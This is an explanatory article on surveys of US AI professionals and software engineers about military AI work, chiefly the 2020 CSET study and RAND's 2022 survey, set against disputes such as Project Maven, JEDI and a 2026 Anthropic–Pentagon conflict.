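# Surveys of AI and tech workers' attitudes toward military work and AI risk

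## Who was surveyed, and the disputes that prompted the questions

Since 2019, researchers have asked people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and technology workers more broadly, whether they approve of military work, whether they would do it, and how they would react if their employer took it on. Researchers have also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

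The military questions first arose from a practical worry in Washington. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, once paid for much of the private research behind its technology. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) explained in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* that by 2020 private companies led the development of AI with military uses, and DoD was no longer their main funder or customer. (Both halves of the title are answers that respondents gave.) DoD therefore needed the companies, and the companies needed skilled staff, some of whom had just shown that they were ready to protest or leave.

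### Project Maven and JEDI

In 2017 DoD started Project Maven, a programme to build software that detects and classifies objects in drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract to work on it that September. Many employees learned of the contract only later, and in 2018 thousands signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

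After staff protests, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees on 1 June 2018 that the company would let its Pentagon drone contract expire in March 2019 and would not sign a follow-up, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Soon afterwards Google published AI principles that ruled out applications including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document it promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone work.

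The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) plan would give a single company a ten-year contract, worth up to $10 billion, to supply DoD with cloud computing. Nextgov's *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI* (2018) reported that on 12 October 2018, the day bids were due, a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter urging Microsoft to stay out. The group gave no names, and Gizmodo reported that a company spokesperson told the press Microsoft could not verify the letter's authenticity.

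Microsoft had already bid, and it did not withdraw. Two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, argued in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the country should have Microsoft's best technology, and that a company that left the market would lose much of its chance to influence how armies use AI. Employees who objected could look for work on another team. DoD awarded Microsoft the contract in October 2019 and canceled it in July 2021, after a long legal fight with Amazon. Officials said that JEDI no longer met the department's needs (Nix and Capaccio, 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*), and they did not mention Microsoft's staff in their explanation.

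Google had dropped out of the JEDI competition shortly before the deadline. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that its cloud service could not then meet some of the requirements. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much the Maven protest influenced the decision.

### Did the protesters speak for the workforce?

Newspapers wrote of a deep rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, warned that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on DoD. Others saw little to worry about. Captain Sean Heritage, who led the Navy team at the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's outpost in Silicon Valley, called the matter "really a non-story".

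The protests could not settle this. A petition shows how many people signed it, but not why others did not. They may have disagreed, not cared, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. During a later dispute at Google, in 2026, a researcher at the company told a reporter that some colleagues did not know a protest letter existed. The anonymous Microsoft letter is even weaker evidence, because outsiders could not tell how many people supported it.

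Earlier research had reached mixed conclusions. Aiken and colleagues cite a small 2016 study by the Center for a New American Security and the Copia Institute, which interviewed and surveyed technology and security professionals and found a strained, adversarial relationship. In a later survey of US tech professionals, a majority agreed that technology companies should work with the government on military projects. An analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 also found no general divide, though contracts record what companies agree to and are weak evidence of how their engineers feel. To fill this gap, Aiken and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI staff directly in the spring of 2020.

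### The end of Google's pledge and the Anthropic dispute

A Google engineer who answered a survey in 2020 worked for a company that had publicly promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that promise from its principles on 4 February 2025, as reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new text refers to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). These are ways of supervising projects and don't prohibit any of them.

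A year later, the dispute was between a company and the US government rather than between staff and management. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold to DoD but barred the use of its products for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets on their own once a human has activated them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Nolan (2026), in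 *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, wrote that Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, struck its own deal within hours of the talks' collapse, and that in early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the label in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not yet answered on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

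Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their executives to hold to the same two limits, but the executives did not fully do so. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the end of April Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

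These events change how to read the older surveys. In 2020, a question about helping soldiers on the battlefield was hypothetical for many respondents. Staff at several of the largest AI companies now work on products that military customers may lawfully use for that purpose, and an employee who improves a general-purpose model may have no separate military project to decline.

### Who counts as an AI worker

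News reports tend to put several different groups under labels like "tech workers" or "AI experts". The Maven dispute involved two of these groups, Google staff and academics. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google's parent company to commit to developing no military technology at all.

The surveys cover five groups, which overlap.

- **AI professionals** are company employees with AI skills. This is the group that Aiken and colleagues studied. Many of them are not researchers: asked for their main activities, 60 percent chose engineering and 51 percent applied research, with more than one answer allowed.
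- **Software engineers** write and maintain programs of any kind. Plenty of them have never trained an AI model.
- **Machine learning (ML) researchers** publish at the main AI conferences. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and in the surveys these researchers are most often academics.
- **Alignment researchers** work on making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Many chose the field because they already thought AI dangerous, which matters a good deal when somebody asks them how dangerous it is.
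- **Frontier lab staff** work for the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They include engineers and alignment researchers, but also lawyers and salespeople.

These groups overlap. An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who publishes at conferences, for example, belongs to at least three. In practice, a survey's population depends on its *sampling frame*, the list from which researchers choose whom to invite. Aiken and colleagues built theirs from LinkedIn profiles, choosing people by skills, employer and location in six US metropolitan areas. This excluded professors with no company job and engineers in London.

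About 4,000 invitations brought 160 responses, a *response rate* (the share of invited people who answer) of 4 percent. A low rate leaves more room for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. It does not by itself make a result wrong.

About 38 percent of respondents in this survey felt positive about working on an AI project with DoD funding, but this figure can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general, including university researchers. Respondents who had worked for an employer with DoD-funded research were more positive than those who had not, and just over half of the sample had worked for an employer with DoD contracts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people with such experience feel positive and a quarter of those without it do. In a group split evenly between the two, 37.5 percent would feel positive.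 If only one person in ten had the experience, the figure would be 27.5 percent, even with the same attitudes among those with and without it. Academics may also want different things from a job. A ban on publishing results is a nuisance to many company engineers, but it could be reason enough for a young professor to refuse.

### Four kinds of question

The wording of the questions matters as much as the choice of respondents. The simplest military questions are about approval of other people's work, such as whether technology companies should take on military projects. Someone can approve of these projects without wanting to work on them.

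Questions about *comfort with a use* concern the application, whoever builds it. A respondent might be at ease with software that forecasts storms for a relief mission and uneasy about software that picks targets. Respondents can also be uneasy for different reasons, which a rating scale doesn't record. Anthropic's two limits, for example, have different rationales. The company objects to domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but its stated objection to autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough. A respondent who reasons the same way would answer "uncomfortable" to both, but only the answer about autonomous weapons is likely to change as the technology improves.

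*Willingness to do the work oneself* depends heavily on what the work is. Besides their general question, Aiken and colleagues described a particular DoD contract and asked whether respondents would work on it. Across all the contracts, 64 percent said they would, compared with the 38 percent who felt positive in general. Both figures can hold because nearly 40 percent were neutral on the general question, and someone with no strong feelings about DoD may still find a project to predict extreme weather appealing.

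That part of the study was a *survey experiment*, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question to measure the effect of the difference. Some people read about weather prediction, others about augmented-reality headsets for soldiers or about back-office software. Because the versions were assigned randomly, a large gap between the groups probably comes from the project described. The answers are still only stated intentions, though, because the contracts were imaginary and respondents lost nothing by turning them down.

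Respondents to the surveys on catastrophe mostly give a *probability estimate* instead, for the chance that AI will lead to some very bad outcome. People in the field informally call this number their "p(doom)". It depends on which outcome the question specifies and over what period. Extinction within a century is a much narrower event than any permanent loss of human control, so two people with the same beliefs could report different figures if they answered different questions. We also can't tell from an estimate what the person thinks anyone should do. Of two researchers who both say 10 percent, one may quit the industry while the other joins a frontier lab in the hope of reducing the risk.

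## The CSET survey of US AI professionals on working with the Department of Defense

Aiken and colleagues sent out their survey between March and May 2020 and published it that November. Some of the questions concern ethical principles that DoD adopted in February 2020. Only the preparation took place in 2019, though other writers often date the survey to that year, as CSET did in a later summary. The researchers held two focus groups to understand their target group and refine the questions, with six people in San Francisco on 6 November and nine in Boston on 5 December.

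### Finding the respondents

The researchers started with LinkedIn users who listed at least one of seven AI skills, such as machine learning, deep learning or computer vision. They kept the six US metropolitan areas with the most such people: San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Los Angeles, Boston, and Washington-Baltimore. In each area, they looked for the companies with the highest density of AI-skilled staff. They did this separately for companies with 10 to 500 employees, 501 to 10,000, and more than 10,000, so the sample would include a range of employers. They then picked people at random within each company and found their email addresses through online profiles and address-finding services.

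The sample consists of people who reported having AI skills. In a pilot of the survey, only 81 percent said their job involved AI research or development. Sixty-two percent of respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, partly because the researchers lacked data on many small firms and deliberately invited more people from large ones.

CSET first piloted the survey with 300 people in March 2020. Two more rounds of 300 people each tested different invitations and a version with only five questions, but response rates in the pilots stayed between 3 and 6 percent. The main survey, in May, therefore had five core questions and 20 optional ones.

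The much-quoted figure of 160 is the number of people who answered at least one question, and only 42 percent of them completed the long version. The question on general attitude has 140 answers, and 118 people took part in the experiment. Most of the other questions, including those on reasons, ethical principles and past decisions, have between 62 and 78 answers. Aiken and colleagues compare the reasons of 34 people who felt positive about DoD work with those of 17 who felt negative.

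The topic may have put off people who dislike the military. To check this, the researchers removed the references to defense and security from some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. A small number of people who declined gave reasons, which included having no time, having no opinion, feeling uncomfortable and believing that the invitation had reached them by mistake. Aiken and colleagues took this as a sign, though not proof, that AI professionals don't answer surveys much. The survey also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of them had just begun to work from home, which may have lowered the response rate. The test can't rule out a skewed sample, because the two versions of the invitation could have had similar response rates but attracted people with different opinions.

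### How respondents felt about DoD work in general

The main question was whether people generally felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with DoD funding. FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, reported that 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) In a group of 140, that is about 53, 54 and 33 people respectively.

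Few respondents felt strongly. According to a CSET commentary, 7 percent were "extremely negative". That is about six people, because only the 90 respondents to the main version of the question could choose that answer; the pilot offered just three options. A somewhat larger number were extremely positive.

The pilot's 42 respondents were more positive about accepting DoD grants for basic research, which aims at general knowledge, than for applied research, which aims at a particular use.

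Aiken told FedScoop that a significant part of the industry felt strongly about not working with DoD, but "not enough to merit the narrative" of a rift. A TechCrunch article on Silicon Valley's stigma against military work, listed by CSET, went further and cited the finding as 78 percent "positive or neutral". That total is correct, but it groups neutral respondents, who took no side, with positive ones. A critic of military contracts could instead group them with negative ones and report that 62 percent were neutral or negative.

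### Reasons for and against

Aiken and colleagues first asked respondents to write, in their own words, the most convincing reason to work on a DoD project and the most convincing reason not to, with the two questions in random order. Respondents then chose reasons from a list.

Asked for reasons in their own words, about 65 percent named the ability to do good. The most common specific answer was doing good for the country, such as by protecting its citizens, but some people wrote about humanity or the progress of science. One pointed out that the internet and GPS grew out of DoD-funded research. Forty percent mentioned research and funding opportunities, including interesting problems, "unique datasets and computational resources", and money for work with no immediate commercial use. Every reason fit one of these two categories, and some answers included both.

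The order was different among the 78 people who chose from the list. The largest majority picked interesting problems, and a smaller majority picked access to unique resources. Just under half picked civic duty, and just under half picked the chance to influence DoD.

The press mostly reported the second result. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Aiken described the biggest draw as "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", and FedScoop wrote that the appeal had less to do with patriotism. The written answers don't fit this account well. Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations. The list may have lacked good options for people who wanted to do good, since it did not include advancing science or doing research with a wide impact. Or people may think of doing good first, then find interesting problems more compelling once they see them on a list. A third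 possibility is that people are more comfortable writing down a noble motive than a selfish one, which would make the list the better guide. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and it seems safest to conclude that both motives are common.

Reasons against working with DoD were more varied. Fifty-nine percent wrote about causing harm. For some this meant killing people, directly or through a tool they had helped build. Others named mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or poor safety procedures, and some objected only to offensive or combat uses. One respondent called much of DoD's current work "basically pointless murder" and ruled out taking part under any circumstances. The next most common group of answers cited limits on publishing, bureaucracy, or the loss of control over a project's direction. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason to refuse. Only two mentioned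 the Trump administration, then in office, although it was an election year.

When 76 people chose downsides of working with DoD from a list, the most common choice was discomfort with how DoD might use the work. Most of those who chose it and ranked their choices ranked it first. The next most common choices were paperwork, security clearances, under-resourced projects and publishing restrictions. Fewer people chose disagreement with DoD's mission, disapproval from their peers or the low prestige of the work.

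Respondents who felt positive about working with DoD seem to have had different concerns from those who felt negative. Nearly everyone in the negative group chose discomfort with how DoD would use their work, and many chose disagreement with its mission. In the positive group, only one person disagreed with the mission, and practical obstacles such as clearances and thin resources were more common complaints. Only one of the 17 people in the negative group (6 percent) chose either of those obstacles. Faster clearances would therefore please people who already view DoD favorably but do little to win over the rest.

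The two groups were similarly divided on the benefits. Half of the positive group found it compelling to advance DoD's mission, and nobody in the negative group did. Civic duty was the only listed benefit for which the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The groups are too small to show that they value it equally, but the result suggests that some people who feel a duty to their country still don't want to work for its military.

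### What would make people more willing

CSET also asked respondents which of nine factors would make them more willing to take DoD work. This was one of the core questions, so 133 people answered it.

Whatever their attitude toward working with the Department of Defense (DoD), respondents most often said that a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, would make them more willing to work on a project. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40 percent chose defensive rather than offensive applications, and similar numbers chose firmer DoD commitments on safety and security, or on privacy and bias. Fewer chose lighter publication restrictions or collaboration with US allies.

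The positive and negative groups responded differently to two factors. A growing threat from foreign adversaries would make 40 percent of the positive group more willing, but only 9 percent of the negative group (about 3 of 33 people). Administrative or non-combat work would make 45 percent of the negative group more willing, against 25 percent of the positive group. The lower figure in the positive group need not mean that its members find such work unattractive, because someone who would happily take a combat project has no reason to say that a non-combat project would make them *more* willing. The first gap matters more for DoD because its leaders often appeal to competition with China, and these results suggest that such appeals mainly reach people already in the positive group.

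DoD had made one commitment of the kind respondents asked for when it adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed DoD's Joint AI Center, said Project Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed three years earlier. The survey gives this idea limited support. Two-thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with the principles, even though DoD had announced them only weeks or months before. Aiken and colleagues gave everyone a link to the text and asked whether it changed their willingness to work with DoD. Of the 72 people who answered, more than half said it made no difference, and almost all the others said they were now more willing.

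That is a modest effect, and it may be smaller in practice, because respondents could call the principles reassuring without committing to anything. They also had no way to know how DoD would apply the principles, and the most common objection to DoD work was about what the department would do with the technology.

### The contract experiment

In the survey experiment, Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five short contract descriptions. With a general question, respondents have to imagine the project themselves, and one may picture a drone strike while another pictures a logistics database.

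| Contract | Aim of the wider effort | What machine learning would do | People who read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian | Assist US disaster relief | Help predict extreme weather | 21 |
| Global humanitarian | Assist disaster relief worldwide, with US allies | Help predict extreme weather | 26 |
| US battlefield | Assist US combat efforts | Make soldiers more effective through augmented-reality headsets | 19 |
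| Global battlefield | Enhance global security, with US allies | Make soldiers more effective through augmented-reality headsets | 27 |
| Back-office | None given | Improve DoD's back-office operations | 25 |

Every description ended with the statement that the respondent's company had the right expertise and was considering a bid. Respondents then rated how willing they would be to work on the project.

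Of those who read about the US humanitarian contract, 86 percent were very or somewhat willing, compared with 81 percent for the global version and 42 percent (8 of 19 people) for the US battlefield contract. The overall figure of 64 percent implies that a little more than half of those who read one of the other two descriptions were willing.

Aiken and colleagues also report that the humanitarian contracts scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the battlefield ones on the willingness scale, a difference significant at the 99 percent level. If the type of project made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the groups were small.

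The humanitarian contracts also scored 0.6 points higher than the back-office one. Distance from combat alone would not explain this gap, since office software is about as far from combat as weather prediction is. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, but they may have found the office project dull, which would fit the popularity of interesting problems as a reason to work for DoD. They may also have thought that a more efficient office makes for a more efficient army.

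The survey detected no difference between projects that served the United States alone and those that also served its allies. Aiken and colleagues found this surprising, because a "global benefit" had been the most popular factor in the earlier question. They think their wording explains it. The earlier option gave humanitarian relief as its example, so people who chose it may have cared about the relief rather than the global reach. The comparison also had only 40 people in one group and 53 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two battlefield texts differed in more than scope, since one referred to US combat efforts and the other to global security.

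The overall figure of 64 percent depends heavily on which contracts the researchers described. Of the 118 people in the experiment, 47 read about predicting storms. If everyone had read about the US battlefield contract, most AI professionals would have appeared unwilling to work for the Pentagon, while with five storm-prediction projects, nearly all would have appeared willing. The gap between types of project is therefore a more useful finding than the average.

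Even the battlefield contracts are fairly mild examples of military AI. A headset that helps a soldier see or navigate can contribute to killing, but it does not choose targets, and a human still decides whether to shoot. None of the five contracts involved autonomous weapons, target selection or surveillance, the uses respondents themselves raised when explaining why they might refuse. The 42 percent is therefore not the share who would build weapons. The humanitarian and battlefield projects also differ in both technology and purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose. A fairer test of that might have compared weather forecasts for disaster relief with the same forecasts for planning air strikes.

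### What respondents would do if their employer made a bid

After rating the project, respondents said what they would do if their company bid for the contract. The question comes from a 2019 survey of ML researchers, which put it only to people who opposed a military project. Aiken and colleagues put it to everyone and added two ways to show support: asking to join the project and speaking out in favour of the bid.

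Across all five contracts, 36 percent of respondents said they would express interest in working on the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid the work. Some would raise concerns with a superior, especially over the battlefield contracts. Respondents were least likely to say they would join a public protest, resign or threaten to resign, or speak out publicly against the bid.

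The type of project mattered here too. Respondents' most common reaction was to ask to join the humanitarian contracts and to avoid the battlefield ones. More people would volunteer for the humanitarian work than would avoid the battlefield work, so Aiken and colleagues conclude that respondents were readier to support a project they liked than to condemn one they disliked.

For the battlefield and back-office contracts, most of the actions respondents chose opposed the bid. This makes them seem more rebellious than they were, because the questionnaire offered many more ways to oppose a bid than to support one, and much of the opposition consisted of quiet options such as avoiding the work or talking to a superior.

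Few respondents said they would protest, partly because some read about storm-prediction contracts, which gave them little to protest about. Only 46 read about a battlefield contract, too few to measure rare behaviour well. If 2 percent of AI professionals would resign over such a contract, a sample of 46 would contain about one of them and might well contain none, but a company with 10,000 AI professionals would lose 200. The dozen or so people who resigned over Project Maven were a far smaller share of Google's staff, so a dispute like that one could occur even if a survey found almost no one willing to quit.

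Workers may also have felt more secure in early 2020 than they do now. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened employees' leverage and made organising harder.

Employees can avoid military work only if they know about it, but only 17 percent of respondents always knew who funded their projects, and another 14 percent knew more than half of the time. Among those who did know, 56 percent considered the funder at least moderately important when they decided whether to take part. Nearly all of the 74 people who answered a related question agreed that they regularly thought about the possible consequences of the technology they worked on. Forty-six percent of respondents thought that their input mattered in their organisation's funding decisions, and 35 percent disagreed.

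Some respondents told Aiken and colleagues that worries about DoD had affected their past decisions, most often about where to work and which projects to take. Counts of petitions and resignations miss decisions such as turning down a job at a defense contractor.

### What Aiken and colleagues concluded

Aiken and colleagues concluded that their findings "call into question the narrative of widespread unwillingness" among AI professionals. They found that views varied, many people had no strong feelings, and willingness depended on the project. They did not claim that the industry was eager to work for the military, and fewer than half of respondents trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest. Most respondents viewed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for DoD, favourably, but ratings of the National Security Agency, DoD's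 electronic intelligence service, leaned slightly negative.

Aiken and colleagues called their results preliminary and did not apply them to AI workers outside the six metropolitan areas. They acknowledged that existing attitudes toward DoD may have influenced who answered. Respondents resembled the people invited in location and size of employer, but no one could check whether the two groups also had similar opinions.

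One of the survey's own findings supports this caution. Thirty-one percent of respondents trusted the US government to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 percent of the general public in a 2019 Pew Research Center poll. AI professionals may be more trusting than other Americans. But people who trust the government may also be more inclined to answer a survey about it, and in this sample, respondents who trusted it were more positive about DoD work. If trust did affect who responded, the 38 percent is too high.

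In its commentary, CSET advised DoD to explain its AI work better. Fifty-nine percent of respondents had no familiarity with specific DoD AI projects. Some feared that they would end up building killer drones, whereas other CSET research had found that US military investment mainly supported systems that assist people rather than replace them. CSET recommended that DoD talk more about such cooperation between humans and machines, but acknowledged that some people would never want to work with the military.

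This advice relies partly on the finding that people who knew more about DoD, or had worked on its projects, felt more positive about it. Aiken told FedScoop that the link is not causal. People who like the military may be more likely to seek out its projects and read about them, in which case better publicity would change few minds. Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, suggested in a summary of the study by Aiken and colleagues that people who do such work for long enough may come to see it as normal, even if it has ethical consequences. Some fears about DoD may rest on misunderstandings, but people who object to the battlefield contract because they don't want to help soldiers fight have not misunderstood it.

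The survey also provides little information about the people who decide whether a company bids, as FedScoop noted. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. Bowne, a lawyer who was serving in the US military at the time, found that these firms saw DoD as an attractive customer, and argued that DoD's contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Engineers in the CSET sample also complained about paperwork, but more of them worried about what DoD would do with the technology.

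## RAND's survey of software engineers on military scenarios

Between December 2020 and April 2021, the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, ran a larger survey than CSET's and asked directly about lethal uses of AI. None of the contracts in the CSET experiment had AI choosing targets or firing weapons. James Ryseff led the RAND work, and RAND published the results in 2022 in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*.

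The Department of Defense (DoD) paid for the study through its Joint AI Center and its Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition. The two offices expected it to cost $650,000 over 18 months. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, DoD's request to the White House budget office for permission to run the survey, says that DoD feared losing access to talent and technology because of a divide between software engineers and the national security community. DoD also complained that most commentary on the subject relied on writers' preconceptions or anecdotes about individual engineers. Yet the request itself states that Google's engineers forced the company out of Project Maven and the JEDI competition, although Google had also cited technical requirements as a reason for leaving JEDI.

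### Three groups of engineers

The original plan was for a much larger survey than the one RAND published. In *Study Recruitment Plan*, Ryseff aimed for about 5,000 completed surveys, including 500 each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, 500 from graduates of the ten top-ranked US computer science departments, and 500 from software engineers at defense contractors. He also wanted to survey 1,000 members of the general public, to learn whether people who understand the technology have different ethical concerns from people who don't.

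*Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that 1,178 people from three groups took part in the survey: staff of three large software companies, engineers at defense contractors, and alumni of leading computer science departments. The survey did not include the general public, so the results can't show whether engineers are more or less wary of military AI than other Americans.

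RAND's name for the first group, "Silicon Valley", is loose, since two of the three companies in Ryseff's plan, Microsoft and Amazon, have their headquarters in the Seattle area. Ryseff included the alumni to reach people who could build AI but had chosen smaller companies or start-ups. The alumni share an education rather than a type of employer, because a graduate of Stanford or Carnegie Mellon can work anywhere, including at Google or a defense contractor.

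RAND planned to contact people by email and offered no payment for a survey of about 15 minutes. A draft reminder from Ryseff called it the "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in National Security survey", so recipients would have known the subject before deciding whether to answer. Only 1.1 percent of those invited responded. The sample was still about seven times the size of CSET's, so its results are less affected by chance. If the 1,178 people had split evenly among the three groups, and each group were a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage in one group would be about five points. For the 19 people who read CSET's US battlefield contract, it would be more than 20 points.

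### What the scenarios described

RAND described possible US military uses of AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios differed in how far the action was from the battlefield, how destructive it was, and how closely humans supervised the AI, among other things. A general question about "military AI" would not have separated these factors. Someone who dislikes military AI might object to killing itself, to the scale of the damage, or to a machine making the decision, and each objection would call for a different response from DoD.

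CSET later compared the RAND results with its own. The table lists the uses that it singled out.

| What the AI would do | How RAND's respondents felt |
|---|---|
| Audit financial transactions | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Assist in natural disasters | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Optimize battlefield supply chains | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
| Use force to intercept unmanned weapons | Overwhelmingly comfortable |
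| Recommend lethal force, with a human making the decision | Significant concern |
| Use lethal force without supervision | 71 percent uncomfortable |

RAND grouped the first four as "Protective and Non Battlefield Uses", but two of them are closely connected to combat. Better supply chains bring ammunition to the front as well as food, and intercepting an unmanned weapon means using force. In all four, the AI does not itself kill anyone, so respondents seem to have been less troubled by AI that helps an army fight or uses force against machines than by AI that takes part in killing people.

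Human control also mattered, but it did not remove the concern. Even when a human makes the decision, the AI still picks out someone to kill, and some respondents may doubt that a busy officer would often overrule it. Others may not want AI to make killing easier, whoever gives the order. The ratings alone can't show which worry was more common. Ryseff's team planned focus groups with engineers and students partly to learn the reasons behind such answers.

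About one-third of respondents at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to RAND's key findings, which Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF) reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. In the table, 71 percent of respondents from all three groups objected to unsupervised lethal force. The one-third figure probably refers to a broader set of lethal uses, or to those in which a human keeps control. If it referred to unsupervised lethal force, and Silicon Valley staff made up a third of the sample, about 90 percent of everyone else, including the defense contractors' engineers, would have had to object for the overall figure to reach 71 percent.

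The figures suggest a workforce that accepts some military uses of AI but not all. CSET wrote that RAND's respondents were "uniformly uncomfortable" with unsupervised lethal force, but 29 percent did not report discomfort, though some of them may have been neutral rather than comfortable.

### Where the groups agreed

The three groups had similar views of the dangers facing the United States. More than two-thirds of each group considered cyberattacks a critical threat, and more than three-quarters of each considered China and Russia serious threats. RAND concluded that cyberattacks worried tech workers most. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a person can consider a threat serious without considering it critical.

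Nearly 90 percent of respondents thought that military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. Since 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, at least about six in ten respondents must have held both views. These respondents supported fighting a defensive war, so their discomfort can't come from pacifism.

Almost 20 percent of the software engineers at defense contractors had served in the US military, compared with less than 2 percent of Silicon Valley respondents. Even so, Edwards reported that the study found more similarities than differences in the groups' attitudes to the military's use of AI.

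RAND also found that tech workers had little trust in leaders, and that they trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. This may help explain why having a human make the decision did not reassure everyone, since human oversight reassures people only as far as they trust the humans. It also gives reason to doubt that a chief executive's promise about how a customer will use a product would reassure many employees. The survey spanned the January 2021 change of president, so early and late respondents may have had different federal leaders in mind.

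CSET's respondents, by contrast, trusted their own employer and academia most to develop AI in the public interest. But the questions were different, and an engineer can trust her own company and colleagues without trusting chief executives in general.

RAND's main conclusion was that an "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and DoD "does not appear to exist". The evidence supports this, but the claim is modest. A company where a third of the staff are uncomfortable with lethal uses can probably find enough willing staff for a lethal project, but it can also expect a serious argument about it.

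RAND recommended that DoD explore working with technology companies on the shared threat of cyberattacks. It also recommended that DoD explore telling engineers in more detail how it would use AI. RAND suggested starting that conversation with DoD's ethical principles, because they show that the department is also uncomfortable with some uses. Cybersecurity looks like the easier place to begin, since even Google's 2018 principles allowed such work.

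DoD and software companies may differ more as institutions than in their members' opinions. Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, analyzed the language of official documents from both. The two were furthest apart on sense of duty, and also far apart on hierarchy. They were closer on innovation and closest on belonging to a group. Official documents describe the values an organization wants its members to have, so a company's documents may never mention duty to the country even if many of its engineers feel it, as many of CSET's respondents did.

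### How the results compare with CSET's

In both surveys, respondents' attitudes depended heavily on a project's purpose. CSET's respondents were far more willing to work on predicting storms for disaster relief than on improving soldiers' headsets, and RAND's were far more comfortable with disaster relief than with lethal force. Because the researchers recruited different people and asked different questions, this shared pattern is unlikely to come from the quirks of one questionnaire.

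The percentages are harder to compare because the surveys covered different populations. CSET chose people with AI skills at companies with many such employees, while RAND surveyed software engineers more broadly and deliberately included defense contractors. Most people who already work on weapons or military software have accepted such work, so including them can affect the average.

Most software engineers in RAND's survey see China and Russia as serious threats, but that doesn't mean they want to help build the military's response. Few of the CSET respondents who felt negative about DoD work would be swayed by a growing foreign threat, so pointing to China and Russia may not help DoD recruit reluctant engineers.

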